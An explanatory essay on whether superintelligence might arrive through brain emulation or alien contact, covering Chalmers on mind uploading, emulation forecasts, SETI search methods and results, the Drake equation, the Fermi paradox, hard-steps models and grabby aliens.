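Someone who hopes to *become* superintelligent through emulation needs the copy to be conscious and to be the same person. Chalmers (2014) discusses both requirements in *Mind Uploading*.

Some philosophers hold that consciousness depends on biology. Simulating a process does not always reproduce it; a simulated rainstorm, for example, makes nothing wet. Chalmers replies by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond in exactly the same way. The person would still behave normally and say that nothing had changed. If consciousness disappeared at a single step, it would have depended on one neuron. If it faded gradually, the person would at some point have only a fraction of their former experience without noticing. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, and concludes that the person would remain conscious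 even with every neuron replaced. His argument assumes perfect replacements, which researchers cannot yet make even for a worm.

A conscious copy of a person might still be somebody else. Suppose a scan leaves Dave unharmed, and there are now two minds, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave. But replacing the brain gradually suggests that an uploaded mind could be Dave. If he survives having 1% of his brain replaced each month, he should still be there after 100 months, and completing the same process in hours or seconds would not obviously kill him.

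Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate before having one. He is more confident that they would survive gradual replacement. Philosophers are divided on the similar case of a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death.

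All the methods now under development for mapping a whole brain in this detail destroy it, so none would satisfy Chalmers's preference. Even a harmless scan would leave the original person no more intelligent than before, and they would soon have to deal with a faster copy of themselves. From their point of view, somebody else would have become a superintelligence, and they would be encountering it.

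Chalmers thinks the original person could survive editing, even a complete redesign of their mind, if it happened step by step and each stage kept enough of the memories and character of the one before. If he is right, a person could in principle become superintelligent and remain the same person, but only if the change were gradual.

### When it might happen

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 possible futures from assumptions about computing, scanning and neuroscience. If emulation ever arrives, the model gives a 50% chance that it arrives before 2064 and a 2.4% chance that it arrives before 2040. Sandberg advised readers to take these dates "with a great deal of salt" because many inputs were guesses. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the futures, but Zanichelli and colleagues now consider shortages of biological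 data the main barrier.

More recent estimates are similar but vaguer. Schons expects a human emulation within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. Schons and his colleagues think emulations of animals with under a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could arrive within ten years for a few hundred million dollars. Whether they do would be a good test of the longer forecasts. The field has disappointed before. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. An essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 acknowledges that several of the project's original goals proved harder than expected.

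The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and therefore before any human brain emulation. Superintelligent AI could then finish the work by tracing the neurons, designing the experiments and improving the simulations. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and for chemicals to soak into tissue, and it would need to test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain. The memo estimates a minimum of about six months, with some $10 billion of equipment, but says more than a year is more likely.

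This is believable because AI has already removed much of what looked in 2023 like the largest cost, by helping to trace neurons. But the estimate of a year or so assumes that the AI is superintelligent and that the rules of learning can be discovered with a manageable number of experiments. If AI stalled near the human level, it would speed up the analysis, but the biological work might remain almost as slow as it is now.

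## How much of the sky has been searched for alien intelligence, and what has been found?

Unlike a brain emulation, an alien mind would only have to be found, not built. Astronomers have been looking since 1960 and have found no confirmed sign of one.

### What astronomers look for

Astronomers look for technosignatures, which are observable signs of technology, because telescopes cannot detect intelligence itself. Most searches look for radio signals, because radio waves take little energy to produce and travel easily through space. Natural sources spread their emission over a range of frequencies. The narrowest known natural emission is about 500 hertz (Hz) wide, according to *SETI@home* (Anderson, Korpela and colleagues, 2025), so a signal only a few hertz wide would almost certainly be artificial. It would also be easier to detect, because all its power would fall into one narrow channel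 that contains little noise.

A civilisation might use lasers instead. Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million programme launched in 2015, began by looking for laser light in the spectra of 200 nearby stars. Other searches look for flashes, since a laser pulse lasting a few billionths of a second could outshine the sender's star. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2021) mentions one such search that observed 1,280 objects in near-infrared light.

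A civilisation that surrounded its star with solar collectors, a structure astronomers call a Dyson sphere, would eventually have to give off the collected energy as waste heat. Collectors as far from a Sun-like star as the Earth is from the Sun would be at roughly room temperature and would glow in the infrared. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues checked about 100,000 galaxies for this glow and found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, which excludes only the most extreme case.

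Finally, alien objects might be in the solar system already. Astronomers have done little systematic searching for them.

### How a radio search works

Radio telescopes pick up human transmissions constantly, so most of the work lies in rejecting them. Movement helps to tell them apart. When a transmitter and a telescope accelerate relative to each other, the frequency the telescope receives changes steadily:

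drift rate = f × a ÷ c

Here f is the frequency, a is the acceleration along the line of sight and c is the speed of light. At 1.42 GHz, the Earth's rotation alone can cause a drift of about 0.16 Hz per second, or 48 Hz over five minutes. A transmitter on the ground near the telescope rotates with it, so its signal shows no such drift.

Breakthrough Listen's first large radio survey covered 692 nearby stars with the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. The procedure was as follows:

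1. The telescope points at a star for five minutes and then at another part of the sky, until it has observed the star three times.
2. Software splits the signal into channels about 2.7 Hz wide and records how the power in each one changes.
3. The software tries many drift rates. For each rate, it adds up the power along the path that a drifting signal would follow through the channels.
4. It keeps signals that stand far enough above the noise, in this survey by a factor of 25.
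5. It discards any signal that is missing from one of the three observations of the star, or that is still there when the telescope points elsewhere. Interference usually leaks in whichever way the telescope points.
6. Astronomers inspect whatever is left and observe the star again.

Each step can also discard a real signal. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (2026) describes a search for signals whose frequency drifts by up to 10 Hz per second in either direction, but cites an estimate that the limit would need to be 44 Hz per second to cover 99% of potential signals. Searching a wider range takes more computing.

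### From two stars to millions

In 1960 Frank Drake made the first modern search, Project Ozma, with a 26-metre telescope at Green Bank. He observed two Sun-like stars about 11 light years away, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, at frequencies near 1.42 GHz, where hydrogen atoms emit radio waves. About 150 hours of observation produced only a false alarm, probably from an aircraft.

SETI@home searched near the same frequency using data that the 305-metre Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico recorded from 2006 to 2020, mostly while other astronomers were choosing where to point it. The data covered most of the quarter of the sky that Arecibo could see. Several hundred thousand home computers found about 12 billion brief bursts of narrow-band power. Software removed interference and grouped bursts that might share a source, which left about 20 million candidates. Experts looked at the top thousand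 or so, and the team chose 92 to observe again with FAST, a 500-metre telescope in China. By August 2025, the team had observed 80 of them. It had found nothing unusual, according to Live Science's *Scientists study 100 possible alien radio signals from collapsed Arecibo Observatory*.

Anderson and colleagues also tested their software by adding 3,000 artificial signals to the data. For each signal width, they found the strength above which the software ranked at least 80% of these signals highly enough for an expert to see them. From that strength, F, one can work out how far away the project could have detected a transmitter of power P:

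distance = √(P ÷ 4πF)

Arecibo's planetary radar is a useful standard for comparison. Within its narrow beam, it was as bright as a transmitter sending about 10 trillion watts in every direction. The distances in the table are for a transmitter that stays on, points at the Earth and corrects for its own planet's motion.

| Width of signal | Share of surveyed area with this sensitivity | Distance at which SETI@home could detect an Arecibo radar |
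|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.1 Hz | 2% | 180 light years |
| 0.4–0.8 Hz | 43% | 65 light years |
| 3.4–6.7 Hz | 94% | 22 light years |
| 860–1,730 Hz | 100% | 1.7 light years |

SETI@home would have missed the widest of these signals even from the nearest star, 4.2 light years away. It reached its best sensitivity in very little of the sky because the telescope was usually moving too fast.

Breakthrough Listen's survey of 692 stars covered far less sky but a much wider band, 1.1 to 1.9 GHz. It could have detected a transmitter with about half the effective power of Arecibo's radar at any of its target stars. It found no alien signals, and neither did an extension to 1,327 stars and frequencies up to 3.45 GHz.

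Breakthrough Listen now mostly analyses signals that telescopes collect for other astronomers. At MeerKAT, an array of 64 dishes in South Africa, its equipment forms 64 narrow beams at once and points them at stars within the telescope's view. MacMahon and Czech (2026), in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, report about 1.2 million usable pointings since mid-2022 and about 29,000 new stars a month. At that rate, observing all 32 million stars on the programme's list would take 92 years. In one realistic test, the system detected the radio link of the James Webb Space Telescope.

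### Results from 2026

Recent searches have covered other kinds of targets and signals. Astronomers used the Very Large Array (VLA) in New Mexico and MeerKAT to search for radio signals from K2-18b, a planet that may have an ocean. Space Daily's *The search for alien radio signals from K2-18b* (2026) reports that the telescopes recorded more than 20 million detections, none from the planet.

Narrow-band searches may target an outdated technology. Human transmitters increasingly spread their power over a wide band, so they are effectively invisible to software that looks for a single tone. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) therefore used the VLA's sky survey to look for wide-band emission and found no convincing candidates. Wide-band searches are harder to interpret because many natural objects also emit over a wide band, and one may lie behind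 a star by chance.

At much lower frequencies, a telescope array in California imaged the whole visible sky between 50 and 86 megahertz. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) reports that 30 seconds of data produced over three million images and three strong candidates. None of the candidates still looked like a signal from a point in the sky in sharper images.

MeerKAT has also observed other galaxies, as described in *The First Large-scale Search for Technosignatures in Galaxy Clusters with MeerKAT* (Cowing, 2026). The search covered two trillion stars, according to *Поиск внеземного разума* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), but that number overstates how thorough it was. A transmitter 100 million light years away needs a trillion times the power of one 100 light years away to look equally bright, so only a civilisation with enormous amounts of energy could be detected.

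### What machine learning has added

*The Robots are Coming* (2026) explains that turboSETI, Breakthrough Listen's standard software, looks for tones that drift in frequency and is less efficient at finding other patterns. A neural network can learn what ordinary data look like and flag exceptions. In 2023, Peter Ma and colleagues applied one to observations of 820 stars and found eight promising signals that earlier analysis had missed. None reappeared when the team observed the stars again.

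Networks can also remove interference before the search begins. *A Wavelet-Integrated Search Pipeline for Narrowband Technosignatures in FAST Observations* (2026) used one to clean data from 33 planetary systems. It then compared FAST's 19 beams, because a signal from a star should not appear in beams that point elsewhere. A narrow tone near the star K2-155 passed the early filters, but ECOticias' *Chinese astronomers searched 33 star systems for alien signals* (2026) reports that the evidence points to interference from Earth.

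Machine learning has so far found no confirmed signal, but it has made searches faster and more flexible. It also lets astronomers search old recordings again for patterns nobody was looking for at the time.

### Candidates that failed

The most famous candidate is the Wow! signal, named after a comment the astronomer Jerry Ehman wrote on the printout. On 15 August 1977, Ohio State University's Big Ear telescope recorded a narrow-band signal near 1.42 GHz, about 30 times stronger than the background. It lasted 72 seconds, the time a fixed point in the sky took to cross the telescope's view. Big Ear had two receivers that observed the same spot about three minutes apart, but only one detected the signal. Astronomers have looked for it many times since without success.

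Interference or a transmitter that switched on only occasionally could produce this record. In 2024 Abel Méndez and colleagues proposed a natural cause, in which radiation from another object hit a cloud of hydrogen and made it brighten suddenly. Nobody has confirmed any of these explanations, and a single observation is not enough to choose between them.

Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1, or BLC1, was more promising but turned out to be radio interference. The Parkes telescope in Australia recorded it in 2019 while observing Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It was a drifting tone at 982 million hertz that appeared when the telescope pointed at the star and was absent when it pointed away. According to MacMahon and Czech, it was the first signal to pass all the programme's filters. The team then searched the rest of the data for similar signals and found dozens at other frequencies,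 including some from when the telescope was pointing elsewhere. Their spacing matched the frequencies of common electronic clocks. Signals from human electronics had mixed together to produce BLC1, and its timing had matched the telescope's movements by chance.

In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues announced seven possible Dyson spheres, all around small red stars. They had searched about five million stars for ones that gave off more infrared light than expected, and had excluded many ordinary causes, such as surrounding dust. Within weeks, Tongtian Ren and colleagues found radio sources that appear very close to three of the stars, and suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars were producing the extra infrared. Sharper radio images later showed that one of the three sources was a distant galaxy with an active black hole. The other four stars have no such radio source, but fainter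 background galaxies could still explain their extra infrared. A few chance alignments like this are expected in a sample of five million stars.

### Loeb and the interstellar visitors

Avi Loeb, who expects humanity to meet a superhuman intelligence within a decade, has argued that some objects passing through the solar system may be artificial. The first was 'Oumuamua, discovered in 2017. It accelerated slightly more than gravity could explain, but astronomers saw no gas or dust that might have pushed it. In 2018 Shmuel Bialy and Loeb calculated that sunlight could have pushed it if it was less than a millimetre thick, and suggested that it might be a light sail.

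A group of 14 astronomers replied in 2019 that all the observations of 'Oumuamua were consistent with a natural object. In 2023 Jennifer Bergner and Darryl Seligman proposed that hydrogen trapped in its ice escaped as the object warmed, pushing it without leaving a visible tail. Loeb disputes this. 'Oumuamua is now too far away to observe, but the natural explanation relies only on ice and radiation, which are known to exist, while nobody has seen an alien light sail.

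In 2023 Loeb led an expedition to recover fragments of a 2014 meteor from the seabed near Papua New Guinea. He reported finding tiny metallic spheres with an unusual composition and said they came from outside the solar system, possibly from a spacecraft. Critics found a similar composition in coal ash. Benjamin Fernando and colleagues concluded that a ground vibration Loeb had used to locate the fall probably came from a passing truck. Loeb replied that he had relied mainly on US government satellite data.

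The third object, 3I/ATLAS, arrived in 2025. Loeb listed several oddities, including an orbit close to the plane of the planets, and said the object might be technological. NASA and most astronomers consider it a comet because it released gas and dust as comets do. A search with the Allen Telescope Array in California found no artificial signals, as Mogensen (2026) reports in *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty*.

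The FAST radio telescope observed 3I/ATLAS for about four hours. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) describes seven signals that appeared only in the beam pointing at the object. The researchers traced them to the telescope's own electronics, partly because their frequencies drifted at the wrong rate for something moving like 3I/ATLAS. They concluded that the object had no narrow-band transmitter stronger than about three thousandths of a watt at the frequencies they observed, far less than a mobile phone can produce. The limit is this low only because the object was close. The search does not rule out a silent or dead probe, but nothing observed so far requires one to explain it.

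### The cosmic haystack

To estimate how much searching remains, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, imagined a "cosmic haystack" containing every radio signal of a certain broad type. It has eight dimensions:

- **Position:** three dimensions, covering the whole sky out to about 33,000 light years.
- **Sensitivity:** enough to detect any transmitter at least as powerful as Arecibo's radar.
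- **Frequency:** from 10 million hertz to 115 GHz.
- **Width of the signal:** up to 20 million hertz.
- **Repetition:** from continuous signals to one a year.
- **Polarisation:** any orientation of the radio waves.

They left out a ninth dimension, how the sender encodes information, because nobody knows how to measure the range of possibilities.

The fraction searched is tiny because it is the product of several small shares. Breakthrough Listen's survey of 692 stars covered about 0.026% of the sky and 0.7% of the frequency range. It observed each star for at least five minutes, about a hundred-thousandth of a year. Multiplying these three shares gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Most of the space to be searched is also so far away that the survey could have detected only much stronger transmitters there, and wideband signals are harder to detect at any distance. These limits cut the fraction by another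 factor of about 50 million, to 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Adding other major searches brought the fraction of the haystack searched to 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. If the haystack were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres, the contents of a large hot tub. In 2010 Jill Tarter and colleagues, who defined the haystack differently, compared the searching done by then to a single drinking glass of water.

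The searched fraction depends heavily on where the haystack ends. Halving the maximum distance would make it about four times larger. Two surveys with a wide-field telescope in Australia took only a few hours but covered so much sky that they account for five-sixths of the total. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the measure ignores how likely a signal is in each part of the haystack, and so may count large regions where there is almost no chance of finding one. Wright and colleagues agree that the search has been far more complete for continuous signals from nearby stars. Their figure refutes the claim that astronomers have listened thoroughly and heard nothing, but it can't be used to predict how long a successful search would take.

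### What silence proves

Suppose there are N transmitters, and a survey has a chance f of detecting each one. If the chances are independent,

chance of detecting nothing = (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ e^(−fN)

If f = 1% and N = 100 transmitters are in range, the chance of silence is e⁻¹, or 37%. With 300 transmitters it is only 5%, so a silent survey is good evidence against 300 but weak evidence against 100. Someone who initially thought 100 transmitters and none were equally likely should lower the probability of 100 from 50% to 27% after a silent survey.

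The survey of 692 stars found no signals, which is evidence that one kind of transmitter is rare. It would have detected nearly every continuous, narrow-band transmitter in its frequency range that was pointed at the Earth and had at least half the effective power of Arecibo's radar. If more than about one star in 230 had such a transmitter, the survey would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. But it could have missed million-watt transmitters broadcasting in all directions, even if they were less than a light year apart throughout the Galaxy.

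The haystack fraction (6 × 10⁻¹⁸) is the wrong value for f because the haystack consists mostly of empty space and unlikely kinds of signal, while real transmitters would probably be near stars. Using it would imply that even a transmitter around every star in the Galaxy would almost certainly go undetected.

The formula also assumes that the chances of detecting each transmitter are independent. But civilisations may all be hidden for the same reason, such as using a better technology than radio. If there is a 50% chance that none of them uses radio, the chance that a radio search finds nothing is at least 50%, however many civilisations there are.

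## How likely is it that there is anyone to hear, and when might we hear them?

Astronomers have searched too little of the sky to settle whether other civilisations exist. Researchers estimate how many there might be from what they know about stars, planets and the evolution of life. Most begin with an equation that Frank Drake proposed in 1961, a year after he made the first modern radio search.

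### The Drake equation

The number of civilisations in our Galaxy that we could detect now is

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Term | Meaning | How well we know it |
|---|---|---|
| R | New stars per year | Measured, within a factor of about ten |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | Measured, close to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per planetary system | Partly measured, perhaps 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Share of habitable planets where life begins | Guess |
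| fi | Share of those where intelligence evolves | Guess, usually 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Share of intelligent species that become detectable | Guess, usually 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | Guess, from 50 to 10 billion |

The terms before L give the number of new detectable civilisations per year. Multiplying by L gives the number that exist at once, just as a town with 100 births a year and 80-year lifespans has about 8,000 people.

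*Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (2026) puts star formation at about two solar masses a year. With R = 2, fp = 1, ne = 0.2, fl = 0.5, fi and fc both 0.1, and L = 10,000 years, the equation gives 20 civilisations. If life begins on one habitable planet in a million instead of one in two, the result is 0.00004, which would mean we are almost certainly alone in the Galaxy. We have no observations yet that show which value of fl is closer to the truth.

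Published answers vary accordingly. Drake estimated 10,000 civilisations, the writer Isaac Asimov 670,000 and the astronomer Carl Sagan a million, according to Live Science's *Proof of Aliens Could Come Within 25 Years, Scientist Says*. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) collected dozens of estimates, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million.

### Why single best guesses mislead

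Sandberg and his colleagues think the usual method goes wrong by multiplying one best guess for each term, as if each were certain. They illustrate this with a toy model in which nine unknown factors determine the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2.

The best guess for each of the nine factors is 0.1, so their product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

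If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the average is still 100 civilisations, but 21% of galaxies are empty. A few unusually low factors can make the product tiny, while draws with high factors produce some very crowded galaxies that pull up the average. In half of all draws, the expected number of civilisations is below about nine.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with realistic ranges for the Drake equation. The widest was for the origin of life, which they modelled as

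fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

Here λ is how often life begins in a given volume of suitable chemicals, V is that volume and t is the time available. The time is uncertain by about three powers of ten and the volume by at least twenty. The rate is far more uncertain, because nobody knows which chemical steps led to life. The estimated number of civilisations had a mean of 27 million but a median of only 0.32.

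They put the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy at 52%, and in the observable universe at 38%. They then asked how much various observations should change these figures:

| Observation | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at any of 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
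| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The exact percentages depend heavily on the authors' judgment. They centred the rate for life's origin on one per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. That alone puts more than 40% of the probability on life beginning on fewer than one in ten billion habitable planets, and the Galaxy has roughly ten billion such planets. Someone who thought chemistry favoured life would use a narrower range and get a much lower chance that we are alone.

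The general conclusion is more robust. When Sandberg and colleagues recombined other researchers' published guesses, leaving out their own range for life's origin, they still found a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They treated the terms as independent, but the two kinds of correlation they tested made only a modest difference. They concede that the observations might be misleading. If aliens are here or nearby and for some systematic reason we fail to recognise them, the figures should move less from the top row.

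The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the existence of life on Earth cannot narrow the range, because we could only ever find ourselves on a planet where life had begun, whether that is easy or hard. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes a recent challenge by Daniel Whitmire, who argues that a fact can support one theory over another even if we knew it before comparing them. Even if Whitmire is right, one planet is a very small sample.

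### The Fermi question

The last row of the table changes the odds most. It comes from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950, "Where is everybody?" In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) note that even slow ships could cross the Galaxy in about 100 million years, a hundredth of its age. Any civilisation that began to spread a billion years ago would have had time to reach us, yet we see no trace of one. This is more puzzling than the lack of radio signals, which could easily be because we have searched so little.

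Perhaps nobody has ever been there to spread. Other answers suppose that aliens exist but stayed away:

- *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that exponential growth is unsustainable, so civilisations stop expanding or collapse.
- *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) suggests that they prefer small, long-lived stars and have passed over the Sun.
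- The zoo hypothesis holds that they know about us and deliberately leave us alone.
- Settlement may be patchy, and we may live in one of the gaps.

Most of these answers work only if they apply to nearly every civilisation. If the Galaxy has had 1,000 civilisations and 99% of them destroyed themselves or stayed at home, ten could still have spread, and one would have been enough. The idea that settlement leaves gaps avoids this problem, but it is less plausible if machines do the spreading, since they need not wait for a habitable planet.

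*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the argument beyond the Galaxy to self-copying machines that make every region they reach uninhabitable. If they travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, a starting rate of about one per million galaxies is enough for them to have overrun half the universe by now. At nearly the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough. This is strong evidence against such machines being common, but not against civilisations that never build them.

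The economist Robin Hanson coined the term Great Filter for whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter leads to a civilisation visible across space. The filter could be behind us, such as at the origin of life, or ahead of us, such as nuclear war or dangerous AI. Sandberg and colleagues think it is more likely behind us, because we know least about the early steps, and so one of those could most easily have a very low probability.

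### How hard is intelligence to evolve?

In 1983 Carter inferred from a coincidence in timing that intelligence is rare. Humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's stable life of ten billion years. Carter assumed that evolution and the burning of the Sun are not directly related, so the typical time for intelligence to evolve is unlikely to be close to the Sun's lifetime. If that time were much shorter, we would expect Earth to be much younger. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that on most planets the star's stable life ends before intelligence evolves. On the few planets where intelligence does evolve, it usually arrives late in that life.

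*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tested how often unrelated timescales match by comparing the length of the year with the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides. Only 1.3% of the half-lives were close to a year. But half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe. If evolution's possible timescales cover a narrower range, a chance match is less surprising.

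Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through several hard steps, each of which would on average take much longer than the time available. For n steps in a window of length T,

chance of completing them all ≈ Tⁿ ÷ (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

where each a is the average time that step would take. Doctors use the same mathematics for cancer. A cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, which almost never happens to any particular cell, but a person has about 30 trillion of them.

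Suppose intelligent life requires five hard steps, each taking 100 billion years on average, and a planet has five billion years to complete them. A planet's chance of completing them all is about one in 400 million, so the Galaxy's ten billion or so habitable planets would produce about 26 intelligent species. If each step takes 1,000 billion years on average instead, the expected number falls to 0.0003.

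We cannot tell from the fossil record which case is right. On planets where every step succeeds, the steps tend to be evenly spaced however hard they are, with an average gap of T/(n + 1). The record fits this pattern, since the most popular candidates (the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans) came about 0.84 billion years apart on average. Carter at first allowed only one or two hard steps. He raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), after climate models suggested that the Earth would stay habitable for only another one to two billion years, not five.

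Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival differently. They propose that there were no hard steps, and that each development had to wait until the Earth's surface was ready for it. Animals, for example, could not appear until there was enough oxygen in the air. On this view, humans arrived late because the environment took billions of years to become suitable, and other planets that go through similar changes might well produce something like us.

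Supporters of hard steps point out that each candidate seems to have happened only once, which suggests it was improbable. Mills and colleagues give several reasons why an easy step might look unique. The first species to succeed may have taken all the available space and resources. Life may have prevented a second origin by filling the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions life had begun in. Earlier examples may have died out without leaving fossils. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the ancestors of chloroplasts only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about them.

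These arguments show that a late arrival and unique events are not enough to prove that intelligence is rare, but they don't show that it is common. Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted Carter's model. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) still argues that the genetic code and symbolic language were serious bottlenecks. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats our appearance near the end of the Earth's habitable period as weak evidence that life seldom leads to intelligence, which seems about right.

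Finding life that began independently elsewhere would help far more, because it would remove most of the uncertainty about fl. *Martin Rees* (Fox, 2026) reports that Rees, Britain's former Astronomer Royal, thinks evidence of simple life could emerge within 10 to 20 years. He is less hopeful about intelligent civilisations. Finding simple life would not reduce the uncertainty about fi.

### Grabby aliens

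Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, used the hard-steps formula to estimate where and when we might meet another civilisation. They call aliens "grabby" if they expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there. Aliens that do not do all three are "quiet".

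The model tries to explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history. If there are six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth has a million times the chance of producing intelligence. About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long. Most intelligent life should therefore appear in the distant future, around small stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it should appear after us, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

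Their solution is that grabby aliens impose a deadline. In the distant future they will have taken all the space, so a civilisation that finds itself in an empty region has to appear early. The model has three parameters, which they estimate from what we observe:

- **How often grabby civilisations begin.** They treat our date as typical of when such civilisations start, whether or not humans ever become one.
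- **How steeply the chance rises with time.** The history of life on Earth suggests a power of between 3 and 12, with 6 as a middle value.
- **How fast they expand.** It must be more than about half the speed of light, because we see none of them.

The last estimate works because light from a fast-moving civilisation arrives only shortly before the civilisation does. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that started a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light would be visible from Earth for a billion years before it arrived. At 90% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 110 million years. If grabby aliens spread fast, most observers they haven't yet reached will see no sign of them.

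On these estimates, grabby aliens already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and each civilisation will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The civilisations' starting points would be roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light years apart. Our descendants, if they expanded too, would probably meet them in 200 million to two billion years. In the two scenarios Hanson and colleagues work through, the chance of a meeting within the next six million years is 1% or less.

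The model's results for quiet aliens are also discouraging. If quiet civilisations last a million years on average, there must be more than ten million of them for every grabby one before we should expect even one other in our Galaxy today. A ratio that high would also mean that humans have less than a one in ten million chance of ever spreading widely.

Most objections to the model concern its assumptions. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, the chance of intelligence need not rise steeply with time, and we may not have appeared early. Kipping criticises the model for depending on hard steps. Planets around small stars are also exposed to flares and may lose their atmospheres. If nearly all of them are uninhabitable, the date of our appearance would be less surprising. Hanson and colleagues reply that this argument assumes life must follow a path much like ours.

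Aliens might also spread without changing how their galaxies look. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine industry could expand this way, which would make an ordinary-looking sky much weaker evidence that nobody is there. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility, in which case expansion could be slower and astronomers might look for faint circular borders in the sky.

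*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) gives a separate reason to take a mostly full universe seriously. If r is the rate at which civilisations appear on empty sites divided by the rate at which they die out, the share of sites occupied settles at r/(1 + r). Since r could be almost anything, that share is probably close to either 0 or 1, and a moderately populated Galaxy would be a coincidence. But SETI could succeed even in a nearly empty Galaxy. If one in a million of its ten billion habitable planets were occupied, there would be 10,000 civilisations, as many as Drake expected.

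Grabby aliens are still a coherent explanation for why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history and why we see no other civilizations. Whether we need that explanation depends on how many hard steps life had to pass to become intelligent, which biologists still dispute. The predicted dates for meeting aliens therefore deserve much less confidence than their precision suggests.

### Shostak's cups of coffee

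Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, expects success much sooner. He has often offered to buy everyone in the audience a cup of coffee if he is wrong.

| Forecast made | Detection expected | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | By 2025 | Missed |
| 2004 | Within two decades | Missed |
| 2014 | Within two dozen years | Open until 2038 |
| 2016 | By 2035 | Open |

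Mayell's *Alien Life?* (2003) reported the earliest of these forecasts. The others followed in Space Daily's *First Contact Within 20 Years* (2004), Hot Air's *I think we'll find E.T. within two dozen years* (2014) and Nautilus' *If ET Exists, We’ll Find Him in the Next 20 Years* (2016). He has since moved the date of the bet to 2036, according to The Debrief's *SETI Astronomer Bets You a Cup of Coffee that We Find Aliens*.

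In *Alien life is not so far away*, Shostak took the likely number of civilisations to be between Drake's 10,000 and Sagan's million, which puts the nearest one between 200 and 1,000 light years away. He then asked how long telescopes would need to check all the likely stars within that distance. He expected the speed of searches to double every 18 months along with computing power, making them about 10,000 times faster in 20 years.

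Searches did speed up, though limited funding held them back. The Allen Telescope Array, which Shostak was counting on, has 42 dishes instead of the planned 350. In *SETI in 2020*, Wright (2021) thought the field had probably made less progress than hoped for in its roadmap for that year. But since 2016, Breakthrough Listen has done far more searching than everyone combined had in the previous fifty years.

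The weaker part of the forecast is the assumption that there are so many civilisations and that we could detect all of them. If the Galaxy has 100 billion stars, a million civilisations means one for every 100,000 stars. MacMahon and Czech report a rate of 29,000 stars a month for MeerKAT, at which Breakthrough Listen covers 100,000 stars in under four months. If all the civilisations were detectable, it should have found several by now. With 10,000 civilisations, it would have to check about ten million stars to find one, which would take 29 years.

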